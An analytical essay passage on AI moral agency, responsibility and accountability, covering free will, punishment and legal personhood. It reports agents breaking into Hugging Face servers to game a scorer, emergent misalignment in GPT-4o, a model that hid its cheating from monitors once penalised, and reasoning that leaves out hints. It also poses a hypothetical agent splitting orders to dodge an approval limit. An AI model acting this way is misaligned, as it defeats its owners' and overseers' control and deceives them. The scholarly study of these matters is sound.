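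By this test, thermostats and simple chess programs are not agents in any interesting sense because, as List (2024) notes in *Can AI systems have free will?*, we can explain both just as well, and more simply, as mechanisms. Language models are harder to classify. Critics have called them "stochastic parrots" that produce likely sequences of words without believing anything, and the models' answers can change with the wording of a question. List cites two replies. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system trained to predict text might form beliefs because an accurate picture of the world improves its predictions. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the internal activity of some language models encodes where places are and when events happened, consistently across differently worded prompts.

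In the attack on Hugging Face, too, the agents' mistaken belief about what the scorer would check explains the break-in better than any description of their parameters could, and OpenAI had not programmed that belief into them. Johnson could reply that the agents sought high scores only because OpenAI had rewarded high scores in training. That is a good reason to doubt that the agents were free, but a weaker reason to deny that they had goals.

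### The argument from companies

A minimal agent, such as a mosquito, is not necessarily responsible for what it does. List gives companies as an example of non-human agents that are also moral agents. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, thinks holding the company itself responsible could have closed this gap.

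A well-organised company can meet the condition of moral agency. It may have an ethics committee that judges whether a plan is permissible and a compliance department that stops the plan if it is not. Outsiders can challenge its conduct on moral grounds, and it can reply with its own reasons. Pettit calls such an agent "conversable". List argues that if a company can be conversable, a machine could be too. He also suggests that companies are already a kind of artificial intelligence, made up of people instead of chips.

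One objection is that a company understands moral reasons only because its staff do. If a passenger complains that a ferry is unsafe, somebody has to read the complaint and see why it matters. List replies that only the company's response counts, whatever produces it. A group can also reach conclusions that most of its members reject. The committee of three managers, for example, released a braking system although two of them would have held it back.

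That example shows that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements, but each of the three managers could say what good tests were for and why an untested system was dangerous. It therefore does not show that a group could make moral judgements if none of its members understood morality. Companies are a precedent for non-human responsible agents, but only for ones that include humans. List accepts that a machine would need some other mechanism to be conversable, and in 2021 he did not claim that any machine had one.

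### Right answers and right reasons

List describes two ways of building such a mechanism. Engineers could write moral rules into the machine or train it on thousands of situations paired with the right response. His example is a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and break the mirror of a parked car. No set of rules could cover every such case. Training may come closer to human judgement, but it is harder to check in advance what the machine has learned.

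Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. Suppose two carers each help a resident who has fallen, one because he is in pain and the other because her manager is watching. Only the first acts for the right reason. Purves and his colleagues write that a machine "simply manifests an automated response" that its programmed rules determine. On their view, a machine might always do what the first carer does, but never because the resident is in pain.

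Porter replies that this describes an older kind of machine. The designers of a learning system give it the means to adapt to its surroundings instead of fixing its responses with a list of rules. She is right about the technology, but a response does not become morally motivated just because a machine learned it. A robot could learn to help fallen residents only because helping raised its score, which would make it more like the second carer.

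The reply needs support from the idea of "functional morality", which Porter takes from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen and which lies between merely following safety rules and being a full moral agent. A machine with this ability monitors how its actions affect people and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. If this is only a convincing imitation, Purves and his colleagues are right. But if the effects on people help control the machine's behaviour in the same way that the resident's pain helps control the first carer's, it is harder to say what reason the machine lacks.

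To find out which is true, a tester has to do more than count correct answers. Suppose the care home trains a robot on carers' past decisions to stop a lift whenever a resident refuses it. In 98% of the records, either the resident refused loudly or the resident agreed quietly. The robot could have learned to respond to the refusal or only to the loudness:

| What the resident does | Robot that responds to refusal | Robot that responds to loudness |
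|---|---|---|
| Refuses loudly | Stops | Stops |
| Agrees quietly | Lifts | Lifts |
| Refuses quietly | Stops | Lifts |
| Agrees loudly | Lifts | Stops |

A robot that responded only to loudness would agree with the carers 98% of the time, although it had learned nothing about consent. The difference shows only in the last two rows. A tester can test a language model similarly, by rewording a moral problem without changing the relevant facts, or by changing one relevant fact and leaving the wording almost the same. The tester can also ask the model for its reasons and check whether removing a reason changes its verdict. A model that fails such tests has probably just learned to reproduce verdicts. Passing them shows that a model can follow moral reasons in those cases, though it may still have been working for a high score.

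The behaviour of OpenAI's agents provides some evidence beyond tests of moral judgement. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm, but later joined the attack on Hugging Face when another agent posted "GO". Its failure to stick to its own judgement does not prove it incapable of acting on moral reasons, because people also do what they know to be wrong when told to, and we usually blame them for it. Other agents refused to take part, although a refusal could also be a habit that training had rewarded.

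Emergent misalignment is stronger evidence that models lack a firm grasp of moral reasons. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o sometimes said that machines should rule humanity, which a student would not come to believe from a bad programming course. The affected models' sound moral answers evidently depended on something that unrelated training could disturb. But researchers did not find the effect in every model they tested, so it may be a weakness of particular models rather than of machines in general.

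### Can something without feelings understand harm?

In 2021 Carissa Véliz gave a different reason for doubting that machines understand morality: they are not sentient. She argues that because algorithms have no experiences such as pain or pleasure, they cannot understand or value what morality protects, and so cannot be morally responsible. Courtenage quotes her description of algorithms as "moral zombies", after the imaginary creatures in philosophy that behave like people but experience nothing. A lifting robot might calculate the force that would tear Tom's shoulder, but on this view it could not understand why the injury would be bad.

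Courtenage replies that sentience is neither sufficient nor necessary for responsibility. Young children and people with dementia are sentient, but we do not usually hold them responsible. This does not affect Véliz's argument, since she claims only that sentience is necessary. Courtenage challenges that claim with the example of companies. If a company dumps sewage in a river, people blame it and boycott it, although they know the company itself feels nothing.

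Companies are a weak counterexample, and a weak precedent for machines, because some of the people in them can feel and can understand what the company does to others. The philosopher Stephanie Collins thinks responsibility requires moral self-awareness, an inner sense that "I will do wrong". She allows that a company can have this through its members, but a robot has no members.

People with blunted feelings are a better test. Porter draws on David Shoemaker's work on people, such as those with clinical depression or psychopathy, who seem to be fair targets of some responses to wrongdoing but not others. Suppose a severely depressed carer feels nothing when Tom cries out. She still knows she should stop, and if she carried on, we would probably blame her, though perhaps less than we would blame someone else. An agent can therefore be responsible without feeling sympathy at the time.

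But the carer has felt pain and remembers it. A person with psychopathy may care little about other people's suffering, but he dislikes his own. Even somebody born unable to feel physical pain has probably been frightened or lonely. These people show that a person can be responsible with much less feeling than usual, but not that something that has never felt anything can be responsible.

Véliz's argument also depends on what understanding means. A machine might be able to predict what would hurt Tom, explain why people avoid pain, treat the risk of pain as a reason to stop, and do all this in new cases. If that is enough for understanding, the machine does not need feelings to understand. If understanding includes knowing what pain is like, an unfeeling machine can never understand, but Véliz then has to explain why blame requires that knowledge when the machine already knew enough to stop.

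Her conclusion would not exclude every possible machine either, since a machine that could suffer would not be a moral zombie. Asking the machine would not be enough to establish that it can suffer, because a language model can learn from human writing to describe suffering whether or not it has any.

### Free will without mystery

Even a machine that understood what it was doing might not be free to do anything else. List thinks an agent has free will if it acts on beliefs and goals, it has more than one possible course of action, and its beliefs and goals control what it does. He thinks it is too strict to require that a choice break the laws of nature, or that an agent have controlled everything that formed its character. A judge requires neither when distinguishing a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker.

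The second condition seems to exclude any machine that runs a fixed program, because the exact state of its memory determines what it will do next. List answers that a system can have alternatives at one level of description and none at another. Suppose the lifting robot registers that Tom is seated and has not answered its question. Four different states of its memory fit that description:

| Exact state of the memory | The robot's situation | What the robot does next |
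|---|---|---|
| A | Tom is seated and has not answered | Asks again |
| B | Tom is seated and has not answered | Asks again |
| C | Tom is seated and has not answered | Calls a carer |
| D | Tom is seated and has not answered | Calls a carer |

Anyone who knew that the memory was in state A could be certain that the robot would ask again. But given only that Tom is seated and has not answered, the robot could ask again or not. List argues that choice belongs at this second, less detailed level of description, because we explain what agents do at that level. The same would be true of people even if the exact state of a person's brain determined what they did next.

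A tossed coin also has two possible outcomes if we ignore the exact movement of the hand, but it does not choose between them. List can exclude the coin because we gain nothing by explaining its fall in terms of beliefs and goals. A critic may still object that the robot could not have called a carer with its memory in state A. This objection is serious, but it applies equally to people if their brains are deterministic. In a survey that List cites, nearly 60% of the philosophers who responded thought that free will and determinism are compatible.

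List's third condition has more practical consequences. A mental state controls an action if the agent would not have acted that way without the state, and would have acted that way with it in other similar circumstances. For example, a committee member's intention to vote yes controls whether she raises her arm, because she raises it when she has the intention and keeps it down when she does not.

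The injury to Tom fails this test. The robot's goal was to help him stand, but with the same goal it would have lifted him gently if there had been no lawnmower outside. The goal therefore did not control how violently it pulled. The pull was more like a muscle spasm than an action, so even a robot with free will would have had an excuse. By contrast, the attack on Hugging Face probably passes the test, because the agents broke in to get information about the scorer. Free will could therefore matter when a machine does harm in pursuit of a goal, but not when it malfunctions.

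List does not claim that free will is enough for responsibility. He allows that animals may have free will, although they cannot judge right and wrong.

### Is a designed mind a manipulated mind?

Courtenage argues that machines are not free even if they choose between alternatives, because their designers have decided what they will want. He distinguishes limiting a person's options from interfering with how that person chooses. A person with limited options can still be to blame if he does what he wanted to do anyway, as in Frankfurt's example of Jones and Black. But if X wants Z to suffer and secretly implants desires in Y so that Y can't conceive of leaving Z alone, Y is not responsible. Robert Kane calls this "covert nonconstraining control", in which the victim does what he wants but somebody else has arranged what he wants.

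Courtenage thinks a machine's design keeps it from being free. The designer sets its goal and the way it evaluates its options, and a machine that could reject them would be useless to the people who paid for it. Adding a random element would not free the machine, because the designer would have built in the randomness. Nor would letting it rewrite its own program, because it would judge each change by standards that came from the original design.

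In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) reach a similar conclusion from Alfred Mele's theory that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. They argue that a robot could have every ability that moral agency requires and still lack autonomy because engineers had made it. They also deny that such a robot could share responsibility as a member of a team with humans.

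Companies are designed too, since founders write their rules and set their purposes. Courtenage thinks companies can still be responsible because their members bring values from outside the design. For example, a board might adopt an environmental policy that the founders never imagined. A machine has developers and users, but they aren't parts of it, so their freedom doesn't make the machine free.

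People do not choose their upbringing either, so defenders of this argument have to explain why having a designer is supposed to excuse a machine when having been raised by parents does not excuse a person. One possible difference is that a manipulator intends a particular result, whereas most parents do not plan their children's choices in detail. But some parents do, like the dictator who raised JoJo to be a tyrant, and philosophers disagree about whether JoJo is responsible.

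Designers' intentions are also a poor way to separate people from learning systems. Courtenage's argument fits a face-recognition program that does what its designers wanted. It fits unexpected behaviour less well, since OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face. However, a machine is not free just because its behaviour arose by accident in training. If a brain tumour changed a man's values, nobody would have manipulated him, but we would still hesitate to blame him for acting on his new values.

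A second possible difference is that children gradually become able to judge what they have been taught. A teenager can hear other people's opinions and decide that her parents were wrong. Courtenage's reply about machines that rewrite themselves would apply to her as well, because she judges her parents' values with a mind that they helped to form. If that excuses the machine, it excuses everybody, so the argument needs some limit on how much outside influence is compatible with responsibility.

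Courtenage accepts that there may be such a limit. He cites the philosopher Michael Garnett, who argues that a person shaped by educators and others can still be free enough to be responsible, as long as their influence is weak enough. A machine with a very general design might pass the same test. Courtenage imagines a robot whose goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which learns how to do so from the people it meets. He leaves open whether this would be enough, and does not say how to measure it.

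Current language models fall somewhere between his two examples. A language model can refuse a request and give a moral reason, whereas the face-recognition program cannot object to its method and refuse to classify a face. The model has also learned from the writing of many people who disagreed with one another. But its developer has more control over it than any parent has over a child, because the developer decides which answers training will reward and can retrain the model if it develops values the developer dislikes.

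List's account of free will leaves out where an agent's goals came from, so the manipulated Y could satisfy all three of his conditions. Courtenage sees this as a flaw, because an observer could not detect the manipulation from Y's behaviour. List could answer that free will is only one condition of responsibility, and that manipulation might excuse Y for some other reason. But he would then have to say what that reason is and whether it applies to a machine.

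### A small share for future machines

Porter thinks that only people are responsible for what today's machines do, but that this could change. She argues that a machine would be a moral agent if it learned to put somebody else's needs before its own goals. Suppose Jacinta's self-driving car is taking her to the supermarket when its cameras detect a woman lying on the pavement beside a pushchair and three small children. Nobody has programmed or trained the car to deal with this. It leaves its best route, stops and calls an ambulance, although this lowers its score for the journey.

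The car must have learned from the people around it to help others to its own detriment, because Porter wants evidence that it has grasped a moral reason. A bee that dies defending its hive also helps others, but it did not learn to do so by noticing what they needed. Porter claims only that such a car is physically possible, not that engineers know how to build one.

One objection is that the car may have learned that helping people eventually benefits it. In 1992 Peter Danielson reported simulations in which cooperative programs did better than uncooperative ones at games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Porter replies that altruism also benefits humans in the long run, and we still call it altruism. But a person can help a stranger without thinking of the benefit, whereas Porter accepts that the car might have calculated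 it. A car that stopped because it expected a higher score later would be like the carer who helped because her manager was watching. Stopping when it had nothing to gain would be better evidence.

To be responsible, the car would have to understand and control what it was doing, as well as act for moral reasons. A small child, for example, can comfort a friend without being responsible for much. Porter adapts an argument by William Bechtel, who suggested in 1985 that a learning system could gain some control of its own by adapting to its surroundings, and held that information has meaning for a system that uses it to adapt. Porter expects that if such cars became common, people would feel grateful to one that stopped for them and resent one that drove past.

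She thinks these machines would bear only marginal responsibility, because they would lack empathy and experience:

| Response to the machine | Would it make sense? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude or resentment | Yes | The machine can take people's needs into account, or fail to |
| Retraining | Yes | It could correct the way the machine responds to those needs |
| Pity or disdain | Probably not | The machine has no feelings |
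| Anger meant to make it realise what it has done | Probably not | It cannot feel the weight of what it did |
| Punishment by suffering | No | It cannot suffer |

The answers in the table depend on what the machine is like, and the last three could change if it did have feelings. Retraining needs little justification, since engineers already retrain systems that nobody considers responsible.

A machine would bear a small share of the responsibility only in certain cases, which Porter works out from human examples. A lawyer who evicts a poor tenant on a landlord's instructions shares the responsibility if she knew it was wrong and could have refused. Someone who deliberately goes beyond her instructions also shares it. A machine that could act deliberately and for moral reasons might do either. The people who put it to work would also remain responsible, so David could not defend himself by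 blaming the robot.

When Porter wrote this in 2021, a machine that deliberately went beyond its instructions was a thought experiment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers came much closer to doing this, since some had considered whether they had permission. But by Porter's account, to deserve even a small share of the responsibility, they would also need to have recognised the owners' interests as a reason to stop, rather than just repeating a rule about authorisation.

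### What evidence could settle

Further research could settle part of this dispute. Researchers can test whether beliefs and goals explain a system's behaviour better than its mechanism does, and whether its moral judgements stay the same when questions are reworded, when other agents put pressure on it, and after unrelated training. They can also investigate how closely training determines its goals. Whether the system feels anything is also a factual question, but it is much harder to investigate.

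The remaining disagreement is about what responsibility is. Suppose engineers build a carer robot that passes every test of moral judgement, keeps to its judgements under pressure and explains them well, and everybody agrees that it feels nothing. Under List's conditions, it could be responsible for injuring a resident. Véliz would say that it could not, because it has no feelings. Porter might give it a small share of the responsibility if it had learned to put residents' needs before its own goals. Hakli and Mäkelä would excuse it because engineers made it, however much its abilities improved.

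## What would holding a machine to account involve?

Accountability requires less of an actor than blame does. A company feels nothing, but it can still explain its conduct to an auditor and pay a fine. A machine might meet some of these requirements even if it could never deserve blame.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a manager, a court, a parliament or a journalist. Consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only supplying information. Transparency is not enough either, since a company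 can publish its records without anyone having to examine them.

Suppose the delivery company uses an agent to keep its vans supplied with parts. A developer provides the language model. The company runs the agent, gives it a payment card and tells it to ask before spending more than £500. One evening the agent buys 20 sets of winter tyres at £480 a set. It orders each set separately, so no order exceeds the limit, and it doesn't ask anyone. The company does not need the tyres, and the supplier will not take them back. The manager has lost £9,600 and wants to hold the agent to account.

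### Which part is the actor?

The manager could use "the agent" to mean the trained model, which the developer runs for perhaps 50,000 customers. She could also mean the running copy that placed the orders, which existed for a few minutes, or the combination of model, company instructions, stored notes and payment card that lasts from day to day.

The running copy placed the orders, but it ended when the job did. If the manager asks a question the next morning, a new copy reads the notes and answers, much as a new employee might explain a predecessor's decision from the files. The model lasts longer, but suspending it would also stop the agents of 49,999 other customers who have no complaint.

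The lasting arrangement is the best candidate for being held to account, because a forum can find it and take things away from it. Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind choose it in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They want agents to be "addressable", meaning others can identify them, communicate with them and make them face consequences.

Even this actor can change. If the developer replaces the model on Friday, the card and the notes stay the same, but different parameters determine what it buys. Whether it is still the same actor depends on what the manager wants from it. If she wants repayment, it is enough that the account continues, just as a company still owes its debts after all its staff have left. To prevent another such purchase, she needs to know how the new parameters behave, which she can't learn from the name on the account. Blame would require something more like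 the continuity of a person's character, which the replacement may have broken.

Agents can also escape their records more easily than people can. Leibo and colleagues point out that a person cannot easily change their body and relationships to avoid a penalty. An agent could copy itself, obtain new credentials and carry on trading, like the owners of a failed business who start a new one to escape its debts.

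Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, divides the actor further. The language model only returns text and retains nothing between requests. Separate software determines whether to act on the text, and outside services carry out the orders. Burgess holds each part responsible for what it accepts from the part before it, and gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility. This scheme helps engineers decide where to put checks. For example, the software could have added up the evening's spending and blocked the second order. The scheme is less useful for assigning blame, because a party can refuse only what it recognises as a problem, and the delivery company knows much less about the model than the developer does.

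### Records, causes and stated reasons

The manager can get three kinds of explanation. The first is a log, which shows that the agent read a forecast of snow at 22:14, opened the supplier's website at 22:16 and had placed all 20 orders by 22:20. The website had a banner announcing that a discount would end at midnight. A log is indispensable, but it does not show whether the agent placed the orders because of the forecast, the banner or both.

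The agent can also state its reasons. Asked why it bought the tyres, it replies that snow was on the way.

A causal explanation identifies what made the difference. Engineers can look for one by running the same agent again in the same situation, then changing one thing at a time. They might get these results:

| Situation | Runs out of 100 in which the agent splits the order |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62 |
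| Without the snow forecast | 60 |
| Without the discount banner | 4 |

The banner greatly affected what the agent did, while the forecast had almost no effect, so the agent's stated reason was a poor account of why it acted. The engineers can run this test only if the company has kept the instructions, notes and web pages, and the developer still has the same version of the model. When they can, a machine is in one respect easier to explain than an employee, because they can put it back in the same situation a hundred times.

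Researchers use a similar method to test reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning acknowledges this.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledge such hints significantly more often than other models do. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning model from the same company. A 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues found lower rates for reasoning models. It used six kinds of hint, including improper ones such as an answer that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint influenced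 its answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time.

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the Anthropic study to 12 open models and reported an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The three studies give 39%, 59% and 74.8% for a model of the same name. They used different questions, hints and criteria for what counts as an acknowledgement, so none of these figures is a fixed property of the model. Even at the highest rate, about a quarter of the influenced answers lacked an honest account of the influence.

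In every model family Young tested, the models' reasoning less often acknowledged hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. A forum might therefore learn that an agent used a stolen password, but not that a salesman's opinion swayed it.

*Lie to Me* also found that a model's reasoning often mentioned a hint that its final answer left out. This comparison relied on counting keywords, so the size of the gap is approximate. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examines the gap by searching the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint. If the gap is real, a manager who can read only the agent's replies gets a worse account than the developer, who can also read the reasoning.

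A model may give an incomplete account without lying, because it may have no way of detecting what influenced it. People have the same trouble. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to pick the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings but explained their choice by its quality. We still hold people to account, partly because courts and managers compare what people say with other evidence. Agents' accounts need the same checking, and the manager should trust the replays over the agent's remark about snow.

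### Questions and judgement

An agent can answer the manager's questions for as long as she likes. But a language model may agree with whatever a question suggests, so she should ask several fresh copies the same neutral question and compare their answers.

She then has to judge the purchase. Each order cost less than £500, so the agent arguably obeyed the instruction. The obvious purpose of the limit was to give her control over large spending, and an employee who split an order to avoid asking would be in trouble. But the company could also have written a clearer rule or put a daily limit on the card. The manager wrote the rule herself, so somebody else at the company should judge her part in the loss.

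Bovens requires the actor to justify its conduct as well as explain it. A language model can easily produce arguments for buying winter tyres, but they are the agent's own reasons only if it can act on reasons at all. Otherwise they are just text that suits the occasion. Bovens also says that the actor must feel obliged to come forward. Even if the agent feels no obligation, the company can get the practical benefit by having a separate program report every purchase to the manager. The agent then cannot leave anything out, but the duty to report belongs to the company.

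### Punishment and its substitutes

Bovens's last element is consequences. The developer could add examples of split orders to the next round of training and give them low scores. It could retrain the model more thoroughly, suspend the agent or delete it. On Sparrow's view, none of these is punishment, because the agent cannot suffer.

Courts fine companies, but Sparrow could reply that the fines hurt their owners and managers. A man who feels no distress is a harder case for Sparrow. If a court takes savings that this man wanted to use, it still seems to have punished him. Punishment may therefore require only that something can go badly for the wrongdoer.

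This weaker requirement still excludes most machines, as far as anyone knows. Suspending the purchasing agent stops it from reaching its goal of a full parts store, but that is bad for the agent only if the goal matters to it. Closing a chess program, for example, is not bad for the program. Sparrow's premise is too narrow as he states it, but his conclusion about today's machines is probably right if punishment means giving a wrongdoer what it deserves.

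Deserving punishment is only one reason for imposing consequences on an agent. Another is correction, which does not require the agent to suffer or even to have done wrong. Engineers call a low score in training a penalty, but it works more like adjusting a thermostat than imposing a fine. It also usually changes later copies of the system, while the copy that bought the tyres no longer exists.

A developer that penalises a model for stating bad reasons may get better-sounding explanations of the same conduct. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

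Suspension gives engineers time to investigate. Deletion protects people permanently if no other copies exist, but it can destroy the evidence. A company that deletes the tyre-buying agent on the first morning cannot run the replays, so it should keep an isolated copy until the investigation ends.

**Deterrence** works through expectations. Suppose an agent trades with its own money and can gain £480 by breaking a rule, with a 25% chance that somebody will notice. A fine outweighs the gain only if it is more than

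£480 ÷ 0.25 = £1,920.

The agent must also know about the fine, take it into account and have £1,920 to lose. Salib and Goldstein, whose argument Leibo and colleagues discuss, want to let AI systems own property partly for this reason. But if the agent can abandon its name and start again for a £50 fee, it can avoid any larger fine. Deterrence therefore depends on making new identities expensive. The purchasing agent owns nothing, so a fine cannot deter it, though a fine can deter the company that runs it.

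Mulligan argues, in work that Leibo and colleagues cite, that punishing a machine might also satisfy the wish for retribution that Danaher described. It might, but the public's satisfaction would not show that the machine deserved punishment. Publicly deleting an agent would also be an easy way for a company to end questions about its own decisions, especially if it kept a backup.

Some recent laws and bills act on machines to control companies. The first draft of a Tennessee bill (Tennessee General Assembly, 2026) would have let a court order a defendant to retrain an AI system and to stop running it until the defendant had corrected the violation. The governor signed a version of the bill in May 2026. According to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, the final act calls for a report on AI by January 2027, and the retraining clause may not be in it.

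On October 28, 2026, New York adopted a law that restricts how chatbots may behave with children. From January, courts can order companies to delete AI models trained on unlawfully collected data, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*. The state can also seek up to $25,000 per violation. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* adds that a developer may have to shut down its chatbot. Deletion can be a real penalty because the company loses something it paid to build.

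**Compensation** requires money, and none of the changes to the model would return the company's £9,600. Some lawyers and philosophers have therefore asked whether the agent itself could owe the money.

### Making a machine a legal person

A legal person is anything that can have legal rights and duties. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, make contracts and appear in court. In "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum considered whether a program could be a legal person. He imagined a program that takes over the work of a trustee, somebody who manages money for another person's benefit. At first it advises a human trustee. She comes to approve whatever it proposes, and eventually someone setting up a trust wants to appoint the program alone.

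One objection to a program serving as trustee is that it could not compensate anyone if it mismanaged the money. Solum answered that it could be insured. Insurance would help the beneficiary, but somebody must pay the premium, and an insurance company can cover a program's mistakes without the program being a person. Another objection is that a trustee needs judgement when something happens that the terms of the trust do not cover. Whether a program could exercise it depends on what programs turn out to be able to do.

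In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider ways of dealing with harm by robots, including a register, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields signed an open letter against this status, arguing that it overestimated what robots could do and could let manufacturers avoid responsibility. The Commission did not propose it, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

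Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in "Of, for, and by the People" (2017) that people could use electronic persons as liability shields, and that a machine that violated someone's rights would be hard to hold to account. Suppose the law makes a delivery company's purchasing agent a person with £1,000 of its own, and the agent orders £9,600 of tyres on credit. The supplier can claim £1,000 from the agent and nothing from the company, which has kept the benefit of every successful purchase.

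Human organisations with separate legal personality have also left creditors unpaid. Several governments set up the International Tin Council to stabilise the price of tin, and it ran out of money in 1985. Britain's highest court decided in 1989 that the council was a separate legal person and its creditors could not recover its debts from the member states. Company law reduces this danger with accounts, duties on directors and rules against fraud. These measures all need people who can be disqualified or sent to prison, and an electronic person might have no such people.

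Leibo and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose between full personhood for machines and none. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, whether or not the machine is conscious. An agent might have a duty to pay for damage, for example, without a right to vote. Their model is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it has caused, although nobody thinks the ship is conscious. The rule exists because ships are valuable and mobile, and their owners may be abroad or hidden behind other companies.

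Their strongest case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own computing and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there is no owner to sue. A rule that every agent must have a human or corporate sponsor would not help if the sponsor has died or cannot be found. They would let courts seize the agent's funds, or seize its registration and so end its right to do business.

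Arresting a ship works because the ship is worth money and the owner cannot sail it while it is under arrest. An agent's software may be worth little to a buyer, and other copies may keep running. A court therefore needs to reach the agent's money, and a law could allow this without giving the agent any other legal capacity. An agent with no money would pay nothing even if it were a legal person. Personhood would also let the agent own property and trade in its own name, which might give it something to lose but would give it more resources to do harm with.

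### American laws against AI personhood

Four US states have ruled out AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports related bills in twelve states since 2022.

The enacted laws differ in wording. Idaho's law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but does not affect existing companies. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. The code defines legal personhood to include the rights and duties of persons other than individuals, so the ban covers a limited, company-like status as well as human rights. It might also stop Utah from adopting some of the separate duties that Leibo and colleagues propose. Tennessee's law became final on April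 28, 2026, and excludes AI, software, hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy. LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the state senate had shortened it from a bill that also defined "life".

Legislators have had several motives for denying AI legal personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, as saying, "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences." In Oklahoma, Cody Maynard was worried about liability and told Kiowa County Press that companies should not be able to blame accidents on the AI (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). His bill passed the state's House of Representatives 94 to 2 but stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In September,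 a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, announced a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient.

These laws address the objection of Bryson and her colleagues, because a company cannot leave a debt with a machine that cannot owe anything. But they do not give an injured person a new claim. As *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out, the law already has ways to hold several parties responsible, and a ban on personhood does not make companies more accountable. The bans also leave company law unchanged. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that an American limited liability company could bind itself to follow a program's decisions. The company would then be the legal person, and none of these bans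 forbids that.

Critics also think the laws are too permanent. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) suggests the laws should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that new scientific findings should trigger a review. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asks a court to find Utah's law vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

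### Registration, insurance and posted funds

The law can secure compensation for people harmed by a machine without treating the machine as a person, as it does with cars. In most countries a car must have a registration number and its owner must have insurance, so a pedestrian who is hit can trace the car and claim on the policy.

An agent could have a registration naming its owner, developer and model version. Leibo and colleagues suggest that companies providing large models could check an agent's registration before serving it. Banks could do the same. These checks would make it harder for an agent to drop a bad record, especially if new agents began on probation. They would work less well for an agent that ran a downloaded model on its owner's computer, although that agent would still need someone to accept its payments.

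Registration identifies who should pay but does not provide the money. An owner could post a fund in advance, which Leibo and colleagues compare to the Roman *peculium*, money that a slave's owner set aside for the slave to trade with. The slave's owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. Under the same limit, a £5,000 fund would leave the tyre supplier £4,600 short. A legislature could keep the fund and drop the limit, so the owner would still owe the rest.

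For rare losses, insurance is cheaper than making every company post funds. Suppose 10,000 companies run purchasing agents, and each year 20 of the agents cause a loss of £6,000. An insurer could cover the £120,000 by charging each company £12, plus its own costs. If every company had to post £6,000 instead, they would tie up £60 million. But the insurer's calculation assumes that the losses are independent. If an update to a shared model caused 2,000 agents to overspend in the same week, the losses would come to £12 million, a hundred times the expected amount. Insurance also gives owners less reason to be careful, unless the insurer charges more for an agent whose card has no daily limit.

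Christian List proposed in 2021 that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it functions as a moral agent or somebody has agreed to take on its liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that a moral machine would need funds to compensate people, and that its developer would probably hold those funds if the machine lacked personhood. That would amount to ordinary corporate responsibility. The reply also argues that it is unfair to make people liable for harm they are not morally responsible for, and suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI. Such insurance avoids the need to choose a defendant, but someone still has to fund it, and a levy on the developers and hospitals that benefit from the AI would raise a milder form of the same fairness problem.

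If an agent has a known owner, registration and insurance give an injured person what they would need from the agent's legal personhood. If it has no owner, a posted fund gives them more than personhood would, as long as nobody can withdraw the money while the agent is running.

### What needs a person behind it

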